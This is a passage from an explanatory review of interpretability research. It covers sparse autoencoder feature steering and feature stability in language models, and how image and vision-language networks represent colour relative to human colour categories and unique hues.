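In the other two models, changing the features also broke more answers than changing random directions. In Gemma, strengthening three features together broke 58.3 per cent of answers to practical questions, while random pushes of the same size broke 1.7 per cent. In Llama, suppressing three features broke 20.8 per cent, while suppressing random directions broke none.

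It is less certain that combining features has a special effect. Suppressing a single Llama feature by the same total amount broke 12.5 per cent of answers and reduced the variety of words about as much as suppressing several together. Pushing a single Gemma feature slightly further broke 38.9 per cent. Much of the damage may therefore come from pushing far along any of these features, alone or together.

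### Names that held up

Some features did match their names when researchers intervened on them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes another coffee feature, from layer 18 of the same model, that was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. It was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Suppressing it stopped the model from continuing a sentence about a breakfast product from Brazil with Arabica coffee. This feature passed tests of selectivity and intervention, and its consistency across languages is some evidence of stability.

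Three more abstract names passed similar checks. Strengthening a feature for regret and sadness turned a cheerful opening about summer into a sorrowful one. A feature for phrases like "would have" filled an explanation of photosynthesis with hypothetical statements, and a feature for lists turned the same explanation into a list.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's main Llama feature also behaved much as expected from its label, which referred to encyclopedic descriptions of what AI can do. Suppressing the feature reduced the share of open-ended answers containing the associated vocabulary from 97 to 40 per cent. Strengthening it introduced that vocabulary into 50 to 80 per cent of answers about soup, engines and tyres, where it was normally absent. Most of these answers were not heavily repetitive.

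Success on a few prompts is limited evidence that a feature's effects are stable. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a feature's effects are across contexts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adds a measure of how much steering one feature disturbs others, and reports that steering rarely avoids such side effects.

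These successes also come mostly from clear examples, which leave the position of the null uncertain. The regret feature responds to grief and can make a text sad, but it might also respond to nostalgia, or fail to respond to mild disappointment. Researchers could ask people to sort borderline sentences into those with some regret and those with none, and check whether the feature's null falls at the boundary between the two groups.

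## How artificial networks represent colour

Colour is easier to test than concepts such as regret or honesty, for which nobody has measured where people place the neutral point. Many experiments have measured people's unique hues, formulas estimate how different two colours look, and an experimenter can specify exactly which colour a network receives. We can therefore measure both the network's axes and the hues that people's colour names refer to.

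### Image networks and the corners of RGB

An image network receives red, green and blue (RGB) values for each pixel instead of three cone signals. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then tested single units much as De Valois and colleagues had tested LGN cells. They used 360 fully saturated hues and called a unit colour-opponent if some hues produced a stronger response than black did and others produced a weaker one.

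The networks had a bottleneck in their second layer, a rough counterpart of the optic nerve. When the bottleneck was at its narrowest, nearly all of its units became colour-opponent. Before training, networks with ordinary random weights had no opponent units. Training on images with randomly shuffled colour channels, which made colour an unreliable clue, removed most of the colour opponency but left units that compared light and dark places in the image. Colour opponency therefore seems to develop when colour is consistent enough to help with the task.

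The untrained units still had favourite hues. These were red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, the six colours whose RGB values are all at their minimum or maximum. The fully saturated hues run in straight lines between these six corners. Along a straight line, a weighted sum can't rise and then fall, so its highest and lowest values always come at a corner. Here is an invented unit with weights of 1, −2 and 1:

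| Hue | R, G, B | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | −1 |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | −2 |
| Cyan | 0, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Magenta | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |

If the weights are random and no channel is favoured, each corner is equally likely to produce the strongest response. Two-thirds of such units would respond most strongly to a colour called red, yellow, green or blue, and an experimenter could mistake this for evidence of Hering's hues. Mollon saw a similar risk in the V4 recordings.

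Training made preferences for green and magenta more common, and the main opponent axis ran between those two colours. The invented unit has such an axis. Although it separates red from green, "red–green" is not a good name for it, because a red–green unit should give zero for yellow and blue, and this one gives −1 for yellow and 1 for blue. Its null is at orange and sky blue.

Harris and colleagues also tested how much the axes depend on the RGB format. They rotated every hue in the photographs by 90 degrees and trained new networks on the altered images. The most common preferences moved to the RGB corners nearest to their rotated positions, so the format still constrained them. A smaller group of preferences, for an orange-red, moved exactly 90 degrees to green, which suggests that these preferences came from the photographs. With CIELAB input instead of RGB, the untrained units preferred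 the ends of CIELAB's axes.

*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.965 between the hue preferences of colour-selective units in CLIP and the distribution of hues in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### A ring of hues in vision-language models

Vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which can answer questions about the picture. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. They used 100 hues spaced evenly around the HSV colour wheel, a common way of arranging RGB colours by hue. For each one, they averaged the activity for image patches that contained a shape of that hue, and subtracted the overall average.

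The 100 vectors formed a closed ring, with similar hues next to each other. The similarities between hues were also closely correlated across the three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. But the ring was uneven, because the hues people call green were bunched together. Savietto and colleagues interpret this as warping towards the categories of language. They leave open whether the language model's vocabulary causes it.

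The colour wheel may explain some of the bunching. Equal steps around the HSV wheel don't look equal to people. In CIELAB, the 30 degrees from yellowish green to green cover a distance of about 19, while the 30 degrees from orange to yellow cover about 74. A network whose distances matched CIELAB's exactly would also put the greens close together. Comparing the ring with CIELAB distances would show how much of the warping remains that could be due to language.

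*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested five models on 957 colour samples and found that the choice of language model affected how they named colours, independently of visual processing. The language model could have this effect without changing the ring, because naming is a later step.

The ring also helps predict the models' behaviour. In one task, a model chose which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target. Similarity between the vectors predicted how strongly the model favoured its answer, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the HSV wheel. The two measures predicted which square the model chose about equally well.

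To test whether the vectors affect what a model reports, Savietto and colleagues tried to change the reported colour of objects in 60 real photographs. They removed the activity along the original colour's vector and added the same amount along another colour's vector. After one such change, Qwen described a red rose as blue. Vectors from averages worked much better than vectors from probes:

| Source of the colour vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
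|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |

The averages therefore pass a test of intervention for six colour names, though only with good examples of each colour.

### Human categories beyond colour distance

A network might match human colour categories only because it places similar-looking colours together. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tried to separate agreement on categories from agreement on similarity in eleven image encoders. They compared the encoders with COLIBRI, a colour-naming model based on a survey of 2,496 people. Its 86 categories overlap, so a colour can belong partly to several.

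For each pair of 330 Munsell chips, the researchers calculated how different the two chips were in the encoder, in COLIBRI and by CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. They then calculated the correlation between the encoder and COLIBRI that remains after allowing for CIEDE2000:

remaining correlation = (r_EC − r_ED × r_CD) / √[(1 − r_ED²)(1 − r_CD²)]

E stands for the encoder, C for COLIBRI and D for the distance formula. If the encoder correlated at 0.6 with COLIBRI, and both correlated at 0.7 with the distances, the correlation between the encoder and COLIBRI after controlling for the distances would be 0.11 / 0.51, or about 0.22.

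These are some of the results for chips drawn as shaded spheres:

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Correlation with COLIBRI | After allowing for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, two sizes | Fill in hidden parts of images | 0.67 | about 0.46 |
| DINOv2, smaller size | Match views of the same image | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| SigLIP 2 | Match images with text | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP | Match images with text | 0.44 | −0.03 |

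MAE, the best encoder on this measure, learned without any words, so training on captions isn't necessary for this kind of agreement with human naming. But the encoders also differ in their training images and other details, so Igali and Shamoi don't claim that learning to fill in missing parts of images caused MAE's better result.

MAE's high score may have another explanation. COLIBRI categorises colours by hue, saturation and intensity, which it calculates from RGB values, and MAE learned to reconstruct pixels. The researchers controlled for CIEDE2000 distance but not for RGB distance, so some of the remaining correlation could come from the shared image format instead of human categories.

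Other measures gave different rankings, and no single encoder had the most human-like colours on every measure. The encoders' colour clusters matched COLIBRI's main categories about equally well. In photographs, encoders trained with text represented the colour of the main object more accurately than that of the background, by 12 to 14 percentage points. For MAE the gap was 2 points or less. Igali and Shamoi also cite a comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which CLIP came closest to people's judgements of colour similarity.

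### High accuracy with weak alignment

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave descriptions of colours to five text-only models and one vision-language model. Some descriptions were plain, like "dark green", and others were figurative, like "garden's darkest night". They then compared the similarities between the models' activity patterns with the similarities between the colours in CIELAB.

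The measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of similarities have the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On the descriptions, it ranged from about 0.0 to 0.2. It was highest in the first few layers and fell by about 80 per cent by the last. Yet a probe on layer 6 of Mistral-7B classified colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy.

The classification task had only two answers, warm and cool, so guessing would be right half the time. It also left out the purplish hues between 270 and 330 degrees, which removed one of the two places where warm and cool meet on the hue circle.

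The two results are compatible because alignment depends on all the similarities between descriptions, while a probe needs only one useful direction. Suppose a layer represents each description with 100 numbers. The first is +1 for warm colours and −1 for cool ones, and the other 99 vary just as much for reasons unrelated to colour. A probe can classify every description correctly using the first number alone. But a simple linear version of the alignment measure compares the whole layer with the warm–cool values and gives 1 / √100, or 0.1.

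The wording of a description is one likely source of the unrelated variation. "Light green" and "light blue" share a word, so a language model may represent them similarly despite their different hues. A probe can also get many answers right by detecting words such as "red" and "blue". Of the 4,677 plain English descriptions, 2,916 contained a basic colour word. In the text-only models, the highest alignment with CIELAB was between 0.31 and 0.41 for these descriptions and between 0.07 and 0.10 for the rest. High accuracy on the warm–cool task therefore doesn't require a detailed map of how colours look.

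Alignment was higher for 122 Munsell chips and lasted into later layers of the models. Part of this advantage came from the small number of chips. When Loyola and colleagues tested random sets of 122 plain descriptions, the highest alignment rose to between 0.20 and 0.26. This removed much of the gap, but the chips still kept more of their alignment in later layers.

Loyola and colleagues also argue that layers with better alignment do better on colour tasks, but their evidence for a general link is weak. In one model, the correlation across layers was 0.70. Only 12.5 per cent of their 120 correlations were statistically significant, though, and about 5 per cent would be expected by chance. In their checks on English descriptions, Mistral's alignment was highest at the input, while the probe did best at layer 6.

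The models' colour similarities agreed more closely between languages than with CIELAB. At the input layer, the average alignment between pairs of languages was 0.56 to 0.71. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn patterns in how people write about colours more than how the colours look.

### A ring needs more than one direction

If hues form a ring in a network's activity, representing hue takes at least two directions. On a ring of radius 1, a hue's projection onto a direction in the ring's plane is the cosine of the angle between them. A direction pointing at 0 degrees gives 0.5 for the hues at both 60 and 300 degrees, so it cannot tell them apart. A direction in that plane could still represent redness, but it would measure only one aspect of hue.

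A concept manifold is a curved set of activity patterns that represents a continuous range of values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found one for colour in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model about 900 colours as hex codes, which are six-character codes for RGB values. The activity formed a bowl-like surface, on which hue ran in a circle and lightness also varied. When they moved the activity in small steps between the averages for neighbouring hues, the probabilities of colour words changed smoothly, so this curve of hues affects the model's output.

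An SAE can describe a ring in different ways. Four features pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are enough to reach every point, but a hue at 45 degrees needs 0.71 of each of two features, or 1.41 in total. With eight features, one points directly at 45 degrees, and the total is 1. The penalty on total activity therefore rewards adding features, though by less and less:

| Features around the ring | Angle between neighbours | Largest total needed |
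|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The features spread out around the circle, each active on its own arc, a pattern called tiling. If the circle represented hue, someone who named the features one by one might call them "orange", "amber" and "yellow" without noticing that they belong to the same ring.

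In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found a less orderly version of tiling. The SAEs used many more features than each manifold had dimensions. The features overlapped, some were redundant, and others responded to several different ranges of values. The researchers call this dilution. Together the features preserved the manifold's shape, but it was hard to see in any one of them.

### Unstable features and weak steering

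Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain why SAEs trained on the same activity can produce different features. Eight evenly spaced features would cover a ring just as well if they were all rotated by 20 degrees, so one SAE might have a feature centred on orange while another has features on either side of it. When they compared SAEs, the features matched poorly, but the arrangement of values along a given manifold was much more similar.

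They offer a similar explanation for weak steering. The hue at 0 degrees is the point (1, 0). Adding one unit of the direction for 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees and 1.41 units from the centre. Adding three units gives (1, 3), which is at only 72 degrees but 3.16 units out. Stronger steering therefore moves the activity further from the ring without ever quite reaching the intended hue. Savietto and colleagues removed the old colour as well as adding the new one, which may help to explain their high success rate.

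Bhalla and colleagues steered by moving activity along the manifolds but didn't compare this with strengthening single SAE features, so the explanation for weak steering is plausible but not directly tested.

It also doesn't cover every way a name can fail. The spelling pattern mistaken for "coffee" and the absorption of "starts with S" can both occur without a curved representation.

It is also unclear how much tiling happens in large SAEs. Michaud and colleagues worried that SAEs might use most of their features for a few common manifolds and miss rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. But when the points on a manifold also varied in their distance from its centre, additional features soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real networks. Colours vary in saturation as well as hue, so a realistic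 set of colours might fill a disc instead of a thin ring.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, challenge the view that SAE features are generally unstable. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. A match required a cosine of at least 0.7, so matched directions could be up to about 45 degrees apart. But two directions are rarely that close by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the result is good evidence of shared features.

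Peng and colleagues also reconstructed a curved arrangement of 374 saturated colours from the activity of only eight SAE features. They argue that a curved shape is therefore compatible with a fixed set of basic features. The example shows that this is possible, but they chose both the features and the range of colours after exploring the data. Tiling would also produce eight local features around a set of hues, so the result doesn't favour one account over the other.

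Peng and colleagues mainly varied the size of one kind of SAE, while Bhalla and colleagues compared several kinds. Features may be stable for common, distinct topics but less stable for continuous ranges such as hue.

### Has anyone tested a network for unique hues?

No published study seems to measure where a trained network places its own unique hues. The studies in this section measured preferred hues, similarities, broad categories or the effects of steering. None tested which yellow the network treats as neither reddish nor greenish.

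Some related work comes close, but Vila-Tomás and colleagues supplied the hues for their identity network, as did Mehrani and colleagues for their model, an early version of which appears in *Multiplicative modulations in hue-selective cells enhance unique hue representation* (2019). Belsten and colleagues' sparse code produced similar hues without being given them, but only for single pixels.

For a direct test, researchers could show a vision-language model many hues and ask it to rate how reddish and how greenish each one is. The hues rated as neither would be the model's unique yellow and unique blue. Researchers could then check whether those hues also have a value of zero along a "red–green" direction in the model's activity, and whether moving the activity along that direction changes only the reddish and greenish ratings.

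They would have to allow for the text about colour in the model's training data. Web pages define "yellow" as equal, maximum amounts of red and green light with no blue, and a model could repeat this definition regardless of its visual activity. A further control would be to rotate the hues of the training images, as Harris and colleagues did. If the network's nulls were still at corners of the RGB cube, they would probably come from the image format.
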